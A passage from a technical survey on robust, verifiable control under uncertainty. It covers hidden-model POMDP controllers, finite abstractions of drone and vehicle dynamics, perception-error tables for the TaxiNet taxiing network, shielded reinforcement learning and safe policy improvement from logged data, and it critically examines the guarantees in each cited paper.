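With three memory nodes, the 2021 convex method guaranteed a cost of 116.0 on the aircraft problem and 38.0 on Evade, and it had the best result on Intercept. Its results were worse on every problem with nine nodes. A larger controller can do everything a smaller one can, so the extra nodes must have made the search less effective. rFSCNet was much less sensitive to the number of nodes, but its slowest configuration took almost three hours on the aircraft problem, compared with 19 minutes for the convex method with three nodes.

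### Thousands of candidate models

A hidden-model POMDP allows a more exact worst case because the true model is unknown but fixed. Checking every candidate model separately is too slow when there are many, but most candidates agree in most states. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this overlap in a method called RFPG, which stores each shared transition only once. As in LEXPOP, the tool PAYNT then searches the candidates for the one in which the current controller does worst.

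RFPG improves the controller for that model with ten steps of gradient ascent, which adjust the controller's action and memory-update probabilities in the direction that raises its value fastest. It then searches for the worst model again. Improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so RFPG keeps the best controller found so far. In a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places, a controller optimised for one place averaged at least one collision when the obstacle was in another. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes that had at most about a 2 percent chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three places.

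In the larger experiments, each method had an hour. The simpler baseline methods could not handle all the candidate models, so they used ten chosen at random. They either computed a controller for each of the ten and kept the most robust, or merged the ten into one POMDP that starts in one of them at random. A version of RFPG also used only these ten. The table shows each controller's worst-case performance over all the candidate models, relative to full RFPG, which had access to all of them. A score above 1 is better than full RFPG.

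| Model | States | Candidate models | Best baseline | RFPG with ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, small | 299 | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | about 4,000 | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | about 13,000 | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | 86 | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, large | 380 | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | 737 | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Access to all the models clearly helped when there were thousands of them and each was small. On Avoid, RFPG did better with ten models than with all 1,600, perhaps because searching all of them left too little of the hour for improving the controller. On the power management problem, using a random model instead of the worst one in each round made performance much lower and less stable.

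RFPG and rFSCNet both guarantee how well their controllers perform, but not how close that performance is to optimal. For hidden-model POMDPs, Bovy and colleagues extended HSVI, a planner that narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. They added a linear program to account for nature's choice of the initial belief, and found that the extended planner achieved a higher worst-case reward than a non-robust planner but took more computing time.

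## How are continuous motion and camera input brought within reach?

So far, the models of the drone have had only a few states. A real drone's position and velocity can take infinitely many values, and the drone may have to estimate its position from camera images alone. To apply the methods for interval MDPs and POMDPs, researchers replace the continuous motion or the images with a finite model and try to account for the error this introduces.

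### Cutting space into regions

An abstraction is a finite model that stands in for a continuous system. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) builds one for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. The noise need not follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

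Suppose the drone flies along a line, and its controller can move it by up to 4 metres per step before a gust adds a random displacement. The method divides the line into regions one metre long, and each region becomes a state of the abstraction. The centre of each region is a target point, and each target point has an action that steers the drone so that it would arrive exactly there without a gust.

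An action is available in a region only if the drone can carry it out from every position in that region. Say the pad occupies the region from 10 to 11 metres, so its target point is at 10.5. From the region between 7 and 8 metres, the drone has to move 2.5 to 3.5 metres, so the action is available. From the region between 6 and 7 metres, it has to move 3.5 to 4.5 metres, and some of those distances are too far, so the action is unavailable.

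Because of this restriction, the drone always ends up at the target point, displaced by a gust, wherever in the region it started. The probability of landing in each region is therefore the same for all starting positions in the region, so treating them as one state loses no information about these probabilities. Most other abstraction methods introduce an error that grows with the number of steps. This one does not, so it also works for specifications without a deadline.

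The method only works if the controller can reach the target points. If the state consists of a position and a velocity but there is only one control input, a single step cannot bring both to their target values. The method then combines two steps into one, so there are two inputs to choose.

### From recorded gusts to a controller

To estimate the probabilities, the method adds each recorded gust to the target point, counts how many results fall in each region, and computes a probability interval for each region from its count. If 46 of 50 gusts leave the drone above the pad, the statistics are the same as for 46 deliveries in 50 flights. The method reuses the same recordings for every action by shifting them to that action's target point.

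Badings and colleagues derive their intervals from the scenario approach, but the result is the Clopper–Pearson formula with the permitted error divided by the number of samples. This division makes the intervals wider than necessary. With 3,200 samples and a permitted error of 0.01, they are about 1.8 times as wide as ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals.

Robust value iteration then computes a policy for the interval MDP. During flight, the controller looks up the drone's region, takes the action the policy prescribes there and calculates the input that leads to that action's target point. As with any interval MDP built from data, the policy achieves at least its robust value in the true abstract MDP, with the stated confidence. This guarantee also holds for the real system because the controlled drone moves between regions with exactly the probabilities of that MDP.

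The proof has a gap because it ignores gusts too rare to appear in the recordings. If no recorded gust leads to a region, the method assumes that the drone cannot end up there.

The experiments include a simulated drone that has to reach a goal in three-dimensional space within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. Its state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and the abstraction has 25,515 regions. The computed controller steered the drone along a short, narrow path in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. With 3,200 or more recorded gusts, the abstraction guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.75. A second abstraction, which treated observed frequencies as exact, predicted much higher success probabilities than its controllers achieved in 10,000 simulated flights. The first abstraction used probability intervals instead, and its guarantees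 were never higher than the success rates its controllers achieved.

However, this experiment allowed an error of 0.01 for each interval separately. There are at least as many intervals as regions, so the permitted errors add up to far more than 1. The theorem therefore gives no overall confidence in the figure of 0.75, which only the simulations support.

The method also assumes that engineers know everything about the drone's motion except the noise. If they know the parcel's weight only to within 100 grams, the same thrust could take the drone to a range of points instead of a single one. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) extends the approach to such cases by assuming that the unknown parameters lie in a convex set, without assigning probabilities to them. It then looks for a controller that reaches the required probability for every value in the set.

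### When nobody knows the equations of motion

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses sampled transitions instead of the equations. Each transition consists of a state, an input and the next state. In the experiments, the tool used a simulator that it could reset to any state. The method also works with recorded data if the noise in each record is an independent draw from the same distribution. Useful bounds require many records for every region and input, so a log of past flights alone is not enough.

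The user also has to supply a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the behaviour can change from one place to the next. Two flights that start a distance d apart, with the same input and gust, end at most L × d apart. Without this limit, the user could infer nothing about the rest of a region from samples at one point. An engineer can derive L from physical knowledge, or estimate it from data under further assumptions about smoothness. If the supplied value is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

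For each region and input, DARSY samples transitions from the centre of the region and draws a box around each result, large enough to contain every result that the same gust could have produced from elsewhere in the region. The number of boxes entirely inside a region determines the lower bound on the probability of landing there, and the number that at least touch it determines the upper bound. Clopper–Pearson intervals widen these bounds to allow for limited data.

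DARSY also accounts for gusts that don't appear in the samples. It uses a small first batch of samples to identify which regions are plausible destinations, and a second, independent batch to determine the intervals. It assigns any probability of landing elsewhere to an extra state that counts as failure.

The tool was tested on ten simulated systems with 13 specifications in total, at a confidence of 99.9 percent. The table shows the guaranteed success probability for some of them, for different numbers of samples per region and input. The last column gives the time a laptop took to build the largest of the three abstractions.

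| System | Dimensions | States | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, reaching a target | 1 | 1,002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 84 |
| Mass pushed along a line | 2 | 2,705 | 0.917 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 42 |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1,037 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 225 |
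| Steered vehicle | 3 | 127,501 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 3,272 |
| Temperature, staying in range | 4 | 20,737 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1,381 |

No guaranteed success probability exceeded the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs, but some were far below it. With 1,000 samples, the policy for the car on the hill succeeded in every simulated run, although its guaranteed success probability was only 0.055.

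The drone on a line helps explain these weak bounds. If L is 1 and the regions are one metre long, every box extends half a metre in each direction, making it as long as a region. A box almost never fits inside a region, so the lower bounds stay at 0 however many samples there are. Smaller regions do not help, because the boxes shrink in proportion. DARSY therefore has a second version that also bounds the probability of landing in a block of neighbouring regions. In a block three metres long, a box fits whenever its centre lies in the middle two metres. With 100,000 samples, this version raised the guarantee from 0 to 0.738 for the one-dimensional temperature problem and from 0.622 to 0.743 for the pendulum. On most other problems it made little difference and took longer.

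Sample counts this large are realistic only in simulation. For the car on the hill, which has three possible inputs, taking 100,000 samples for each combination of region and input requires about 75 billion transitions.

### Why the number of regions explodes

Cutting each of n dimensions into r parts gives rⁿ regions, which is the continuous version of state explosion. A full description of a drone's motion takes 12 numbers, for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. With only five parts per dimension, the drone's state space has about 244 million regions.

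The largest problem in Badings and colleagues' 2023 paper involves a satellite that has to dock with another and avoid a third. The state has six dimensions, and the abstraction has 158,125 regions, even with four of the dimensions divided into only five parts each. This gives about 25 billion combinations of an action and a next region. The probability of landing in a region depends only on where it lies relative to the target point, so on a regular grid many combinations share a probability interval, and at most 6.4 million different intervals remain. With fewer intervals, each gets a larger share of the permitted error, and here the shares do add up to 5 percent, which gives an overall confidence of 95 percent.

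With 20,000 noise samples, the interval MDP had 560 million transitions and exceeded the computer's 64 GB of memory. Badings and colleagues therefore merge states with similar prospects, working backwards from the deadline. When one action remains, only reaching the target matters, so all other regions can count as a single failure state. At earlier steps, the program sorts regions into 100 groups by their guaranteed success probability and gives each group the lowest value among its members. The resulting guarantee may be too pessimistic but remains valid. With merging, the program solved the case that had run out of memory. For a smaller case with 3,200 samples, it guaranteed a success probability of 0.56, while the simulated success rate was 0.74.

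Merging works only with a deadline, and it doesn't reduce the number of regions the program must first construct. That number still grows exponentially, which helps explain why DARSY's benchmarks stop at four dimensions.

### Replacing the camera with a table

All these methods assume that the controller receives the drone's true position, but a camera-based controller receives only a neural network's estimate.

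Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network misreads each true situation. Their case is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The researchers divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. For the heading, this gave the following frequencies:

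| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 7,035 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 1,972 |

The table turns the whole system into a Markov chain. In each step, the model draws a reading at random from the row for the true situation, the controller chooses a turn based on that reading, and the aircraft moves. The chain's size does not depend on the size of the network. The aircraft must stay on the taxiway, which means within 8 metres of the line, and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from the line. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

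Misreadings can lead to failure in the first two steps. In the published model, an aircraft that is centred and heading straight continues straight with probability only 0.61, and it wrongly turns right with probability 0.27. Once it is angled to the right, it turns right again with probability 0.037, mostly because TaxiNet misreads it as centred and heading left. The second turn exceeds the permitted angle, so the aircraft violates the heading requirement within two steps with probability about 0.01.

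To reduce such errors, the researchers added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects images the network is likely to misread. About 82 percent of the images passed, and TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 76 percent of these, compared with 70 percent of all images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it stops if ten in a row fail. In the model, the probability that ten given pictures all fail is about 3 in 100 million. But the model treats these failures as independent, whereas glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next. The model also treats misreadings at successive steps as independent, though the same glare could probably cause several in a row.

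The frequencies in the table are estimates, so they need confidence intervals. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated these for the whole system's failure probability, but their tool could not go beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out misclassifications that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-heading images as right-heading, but the true rate of this error could still be about one in a thousand.

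*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead puts a Clopper–Pearson interval on every entry, including those with a count of 0. At 95 percent confidence for the nine heading entries together, the 0.675 becomes an interval from about 0.66 to 0.69, and the 0 becomes one from 0 to about 0.003. The result is a robust POMDP in which only the observation probabilities are uncertain.

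While the system runs, their program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each possible state. In a two-state example, the probability of one state lies between 0.4 and 0.6 before a reading and between 0.54 and 0.87 after it. Calculating the exact set of possible beliefs would take too long, since the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The program therefore encloses the possible beliefs in a larger set, using linear programs and the McCormick envelopes that Schnitzer and colleagues used for products of parameters. This method kept the guarantee valid on the smaller of four test problems but was too slow for the largest.

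The taxiing model still lacks a proof that a real aircraft follows its simple, handwritten rules for moving between the distance and heading classes. A full proof would have to combine the table with an abstraction of the aircraft's motion like the one for the drone.

### Bounding the error instead of counting it

Conformal prediction is another way to summarise a network's errors, using a bound that the error on a new image will probably not exceed. Suppose an engineer has 99 images with known positions, calculates the network's error on each and sorts the errors by size. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest of the original errors with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

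If the bound on the perception error is half a metre, for example, the true position lies within half a metre of the estimate. An engineer can then calculate every position the system could reach in the next step from anywhere in that range, repeat this for each step until the deadline, and check that none of these positions is unsafe.

The permitted failure probabilities add up over the steps, as they do over the intervals of an interval MDP. To be 95 percent sure that the bound holds at all 20 steps, the engineer can allow a failure probability of 0.0025 per step, which requires at least 399 images. The resulting bound is close to the largest error in the data, so the set of reachable positions may grow until it includes unsafe ones, even if the system is safe.

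Part of this caution is avoidable because a network's accuracy depends on the situation. TaxiNet misclassified 4 percent of left-heading images but 48 percent of right-heading ones, so a single bound for both would be much too loose for left-heading images. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, and obtained tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods for a simulated car on a hill. However, the analysis then has to branch whenever the system could be in more than one part of the state space. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the parts and merges branches to keep their number manageable, which loses some precision.

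A controller can also be verified without error statistics if the scene is simple enough to describe geometrically. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits an image into its objects, calculates how each pixel can change as they move, and passes these bounds to a program that verifies the network. The method has worked on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but no comparable description exists for more complex scenes such as a taxiway in the rain.

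### When tomorrow's images are different

The error table and the conformal bound both assume that images in deployment resemble those in the test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it "a challenging but important task for future research".

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways it can fail. One is that a new controller may bring the system into different situations. For example, TaxiNet's heading accuracy of 70 percent is an average over a test set in which 63 percent of the images show an aircraft heading straight. If a new controller kept the aircraft heading straight half the time and to the right the other half, the accuracy would fall to 60 percent, although no row of the table had changed. An uncorrected conformal bound calculated from the whole test set can fail for the same reason. The table remains valid because it has a separate row for each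 situation.

A change in the rows themselves is more serious. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured such a change by dividing TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25 percent on bright images and 53.87 percent on dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, TaxiNet read 964 bright images correctly and misread 44 as showing it heading left. It read 499 dark images correctly and misread 621 as showing it heading left.

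They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each. The figures are for the worst starting position, given that the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability of at least 0.9.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
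| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark. Intervals on its entries would not correct this, because they account only for the limited number of images.

Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition. For each condition, the program calculates once how a stretch of 20 steps changes the probabilities of all states, and it can then combine these results in any order. Preparing both lighting conditions took 80 seconds, while PRISM needed 482 seconds to analyse 64 bright stretches as a single model. They used the same method for a simulated model race car, with left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. The car's risk of failure was 0.338 over four left turns and 0.069 over four right turns.

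An operator who cannot predict the order of the conditions can use a bound that covers every order. The bound requires a property of the starting probabilities, such as "centred with probability at least 0.9", that holds again at the end of each stretch if it held at the beginning and the aircraft did not fail. If the risk of failure in a stretch that starts with this property is at most ε in every condition, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.05, the aircraft fails during four stretches in any mixture of light with probability at most 0.19. The bound is usually too pessimistic because it assumes the worst condition in every stretch.

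These calculations cover only the listed conditions. Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to name the conditions and supply representative images of each, so a table for darkness does not cover a wet taxiway that nobody has photographed. For unlisted conditions, an engineer can still ask how much worse the readings could become before the system violates its specification, as Kraske and colleagues do for POMDP controllers. If a system tolerates a drop of only a few percentage points, TaxiNet's 37-point drop between bright and dark images suggests that the margin is too small.

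## How can a system improve from experience without becoming unsafe?

An engineer who computes a drone's policy in advance can verify it before takeoff. A system that learns during operation keeps changing its policy, and some of the policies it tries before finding a good one may be dangerous.

Many systems that improve from experience use reinforcement learning. The learning program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. It repeats this thousands or millions of times and gradually shifts its policy towards the actions that brought the most reward. The agent needs no model of its environment, but it has to try actions with unknown effects, often at random. It therefore usually has to crash to learn that an action causes crashes. A designer can penalise every crash heavily, but the agent still has to crash to receive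 the penalty, and it may later accept some risk of crashing in exchange for a higher reward.

Shielding restricts what the agent may do while it learns. Safe policy improvement computes a better policy from records of the old one, without any experiments.

### How a shield decides what to allow

A shield is a component that blocks any action after which the safety requirement could no longer be guaranteed. Suppose a drone flies out from a charger along a street and must return before its battery is empty. Flying one block takes one unit of charge in calm air and two in a gust. At each step, the drone flies one block farther out or one block back.

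To find the safe situations, the designer starts with every combination of distance and charge in which the drone has not yet failed, and discards those in which every action could lead immediately to failure. One of these is being one block out with one unit of charge left, because a gust on the way back would use two. The next round discards situations in which every action could lead to a discarded one. These include being two blocks out with three units, because a gust on the way home would leave the drone one block out with one unit. When a round discards nothing more, the remaining situations are those with at least two units per block of distance.

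The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in this safe set. A drone two blocks out may fly further only if it has at least eight units, because a gust could leave it three blocks out with two units fewer, and it would need six to get home from there. The agent can learn any behavior that uses only allowed actions.

The calculation did not use the probability of a gust. If a requirement must hold with certainty, a one-in-a-million outcome matters as much as a common one, so the designer needs to know only which transitions are possible. This helps greatly when data are scarce, but the list of possible transitions must be complete. If a storm can make the drone use three units per block and the designer left this out, the shield will allow flights from which the drone cannot return.

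Listing too many transitions is less harmful. A designer who wrongly includes the three-unit storm gets a shield that requires 12 units instead of 8, which is still safe. The exception is when the system must reach a goal as well as avoid failure, because a transition that doesn't exist could make a dead end look like a way to the goal.

### When the system cannot see its state

If some of the state is hidden, the shield bases its decisions on the set of states the system might be in, and it can track this set without probabilities too. Suppose the drone's battery gauge can be off by one unit. If the drone is two blocks out and the gauge reads eight units, it might have only seven, so the shield sends it home.

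An action must be safe in every state the system might be in. If an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a fork and the drone cannot see which, there is a safe way past in each case, but no single action is safe in both. The shield has to stop the drone from entering the fork until the drone has found out which side is blocked.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined such shields with five reinforcement learning methods based on neural networks and tested them on six simulated grid tasks. These included crossing a field of traps without knowing the exact starting position, driving a rover that must refuel, and escaping from a faster robot. The specification was to avoid all bad states and eventually reach a target, both with probability 1. Including the target matters because a shield that only has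 to prevent failures may block every action and leave the agent stuck.

The table shows how often agents trained with REINFORCE, one of the five methods, violated the specification in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
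| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, since the shield's list of transitions matched the simulator exactly. More surprising is the last row, where the agent learned to avoid most of the blocked actions by itself during the phase-out, as the program slowly lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. Phasing out the shield could be useful where it is stricter than necessary, but the guarantee holds only while the shield is always on.

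Shielded agents also tended to learn faster. On the field of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. The shielded agent therefore received the reward for success from the start, while the unshielded agent almost never did. Carr and colleagues also gave some unshielded agents the set of possible states as an extra input. This helped them learn, but they still violated the specification.

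The shield helped little in the task of escaping the faster robot, where it seldom blocked an action. A random agent reached the exit in about 1 percent of episodes without a shield and 8 percent with one. The theorem guarantees that an agent that keeps trying all its allowed actions will eventually reach the target, but it gives no bound on how long this takes.

### Building a large shield from small ones

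Computing a shield soon becomes too slow because the number of sets of possible states can grow exponentially. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. States just across a border belong to both parts, so each shield can check where the agent might leave that shield's part. At runtime, the agent may take an action only if all of these shields allow it.

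The table compares a single shield with the divided version, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Task | States in full model | Time for single shield (seconds) | States per part | Time for divided shield (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Traps, 20 by 20 | 401 | timeout | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuelling, medium | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuelling, large | 4,609 | timeout | 1,235 | 860 |
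| Catching a robot, medium | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Catching a robot, large | 49,235 | timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 |

In these three families, the largest model solved with a divided shield has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield. This is much less than the improvement of two orders of magnitude over earlier methods that the paper claims. The paper gives no full state count for the largest model in a fourth family.

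Agents with divided shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75 percent of runs during learning, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield and 25 percent for agents without one. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95 percent of runs. The violation counts for unshielded agents were probably carried over from the 2022 paper, because they are identical even though the new experiments cover four tasks instead of six.

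Dividing the shield can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the drone might be in either of two quadrants, and one quadrant's shield allows only a left turn while the other's allows only a right turn. Then no action is allowed by both shields. The paper's proof guarantees that every permitted action is safe, but not that there always is one. A single shield for the whole model avoids this by keeping the drone out of such situations.

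### When every action carries some risk

A shield that allows only routes certain to avoid a crash would block both of the drone's routes to the pad, because either can end in one. The operator can instead set the shield to allow a route only if it succeeds with probability at least 0.9.

The long route succeeds with probability 0.9025, so the shield always allows it. The short route succeeds with probability 0.98 − 0.2g, where g is the probability the drone assigns to gusts, so the shield blocks it once g exceeds 0.4. Before any reading or after a calm one, g is at most 0.3 and the drone may take either route. A gusty reading raises g to 0.632, which leaves only the long route.

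Probabilities now matter again, and so does uncertainty about them. If the sensor's accuracy can vary between 0.7 and 0.9, g can be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.62 after a calm reading followed by a gusty one. A cautious shield then blocks the short route, even though the air may be calm.

If the operator raises the threshold to 0.91, no route is permitted after a gusty reading, because the short one succeeds with probability 0.85 and the long one with 0.9025. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes in its theory that this never happens. When it does, the paper's program allows the action that comes closest to the threshold, along with any others nearly as good. The drone would sensibly take the long route, but the shield would no longer guarantee a success probability of 0.91.

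Thresholds can also let risk build up over several decisions. Suppose a drone passes ten junctions, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that ends in a crash 5 percent of the time. The shield evaluates each action as if the drone will act as safely as possible afterwards, so every shortcut has a 0.95 probability of success and passes the 0.9 threshold. But a drone that takes all ten shortcuts succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The 2026 paper's shield has this weakness because it ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. Every action of its "safe policy" passes the test, but the whole mission may still succeed with less than the stated probability. Other shields enforce the requirement from the initial state, which avoids the problem but is harder to compute.

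### Changing a policy only where the data suffice

Sometimes even shielded experiments are too dangerous or expensive, and all that exists is a log of what an old policy did. Safe policy improvement uses this log to compute a new policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

performance of new policy ≥ performance of old policy − ζ

where ζ is a margin of permitted loss. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is not much worse than the old one. If the old policy crashed often, the new one may too.

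*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) gives a version that needs no margin. The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the old policy across the uncertainty set, which contains the models consistent with the data. Keeping the old policy gives an improvement of 0 in every model, so the chosen policy performs at least as well as the old one in all of them.

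This can give a different answer from maximising the guaranteed success rate. With the original records of 50 short flights and 1,000 on each leg of the long route, the long route had the better guarantee, 0.81 against 0.70. But the short route's success probability could be as high as 1, so switching away from it could lower the success rate by as much as 0.19. The method of Petrik and colleagues therefore keeps the short route for an operator who already flies it. It would also keep the long route for an operator who already flies that.

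*SNPL* (2025) keeps only candidate policies whose lower confidence bounds show that they meet the desired changes. If none passes, it too returns the old policy.

The most common algorithm, SPIBB (Laroche et al., 2019), makes this choice separately for each action. Suppose a log of 1,000 flights contains 300 by the short route, 600 by the long route and 100 along a river, and the algorithm requires more than 200 trials of a route before changing how often the policy takes it. The river route has too few, so the new policy still takes it on 10 percent of flights. The other 90 percent all go to whichever of the other two routes has the better record, here the short one. The new policy would keep flying along the river even if half of those 100 flights had crashed, because the algorithm relies on the old policy being acceptable wherever data are lacking.

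### How much data the guarantee needs

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, greatly reduced the number of trials required for a given margin. In their main formula, an action needs

N = 32 × V² / (ζ² × (1 − γ)²) × ln(8 × S² × A² / δ)

trials before the algorithm may change how often the policy takes it. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and V is the largest value, positive or negative, that any policy can have. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

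The earlier formula had 2 × S × A × 2^S / δ inside the logarithm. The factor 2^S came from an L1 ball, whose size depends on the number of possible next states, and in the worst case an action can lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues keep the ball small by splitting each action into a series of questions with two answers. For a drone that may land, hover or crash, the first question is whether it lands and the second, if it does not, is whether it hovers or crashes. The split adds artificial states, which is why S and A are squared, but it is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change.

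For a model with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the formulas give the following numbers of trials per action in each state:

| States | Earlier formula | Two-outcome formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 33 million |

A second version by Wienhöft and colleagues needs about 16 million trials for 100 states. It relies on the Bayesian assumption that all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely at first.

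Even the lowest of these numbers is too large to use in practice, as Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge. Users therefore pick a much smaller threshold and calculate the margin afterwards. With a threshold of 200 trials, the two-outcome formula gives the 100-state model a margin of about 32, minus the improvement estimated from the data. But every policy's value in that model lies between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 worse than another, and the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy. Engelen and colleagues report a margin of about 2,895 for a simulated taxi with the same threshold. In their rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the margin from 41 to 19.

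The method can still be useful without a meaningful margin. Wienhöft and colleagues tested it on three small problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. An algorithm that treated observed frequencies as exact often performed far worse than the old policy in its worst runs. SPIBB was much more reliable, and in a grid world the new bounds let it start improving on the old policy with about half as much data. But this reliability is an experimental result, and it comes from staying close to a policy that already worked.

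### When the log leaves out part of the state

These methods assume that the log records the full state. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) instead assumes that a fixed number of recent observations contains everything relevant to the future. Each combination of memory node and observation then acts as a state of an ordinary MDP, so SPIBB can count how often each action was tried there.

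The assumption fails for the drone that waits on the ground for more wind readings, because its belief depends on all the readings so far. It also fails in two of the three test problems, one in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and another in which a voicemail system must find out whether a user wants to keep a message. The third problem, a maze, almost satisfies the assumption with two observations, and there the new policies were reliably better than the old one.

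In the voicemail problem, an old policy that used only the latest observation chose its actions partly at random. With plenty of data, SPIBB replaced it with a deterministic policy that performed worse, because the randomness had been making up for the missing memory. Letting the new policy remember one more observation helped, but more data did not, and neither did a higher threshold alone.

### A shield computed from the log

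A shield can remove the need to trust the old policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* builds an interval MDP from the log, computes each action's guaranteed probability of success, and blocks actions whose probability is below a threshold in both the old and new policies. It assumes the user knows which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe.

For the log of 1,000 flights, Hoeffding intervals at 95 percent confidence put the probability of avoiding a crash at no less than 0.83 for the short route, 0.78 for the long route and, if half of its flights crashed, 0.34 for the river route. A shield that requires at least 0.75 therefore removes the river route, which SPIBB alone would have kept. A shield that requires at least 0.9 would block all three routes.

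The experiments covered three problems with 26 to 64 states and a two-ghost maze with about 118,000 states, each repeated 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all the runs without one. With more data, the shielded version of the old policy sometimes got worse, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the same threshold.

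The formal guarantee is weakest for the small logs on which the shield helped most. Actions with only a few trials have intervals from almost 0 to 1, so often no action can have passed the threshold, and the program must have fallen back on the one that came closest. The program also centres the intervals on estimates that a prior assumption pulls towards equal probabilities, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequencies. The stated 90 percent confidence therefore doesn't strictly follow, though the difference between the estimates and the frequencies shrinks as the log grows.

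## How can a guarantee cover people whose behaviour cannot be controlled?

A shield can block a drone's unsafe actions, but it cannot make an operator answer a call or a pilot respond to an alarm. Any guarantee for a system that works with people depends on an assumption about their behaviour. A weaker assumption covers more kinds of behaviour but lowers the guaranteed performance.

### Four models of one operator

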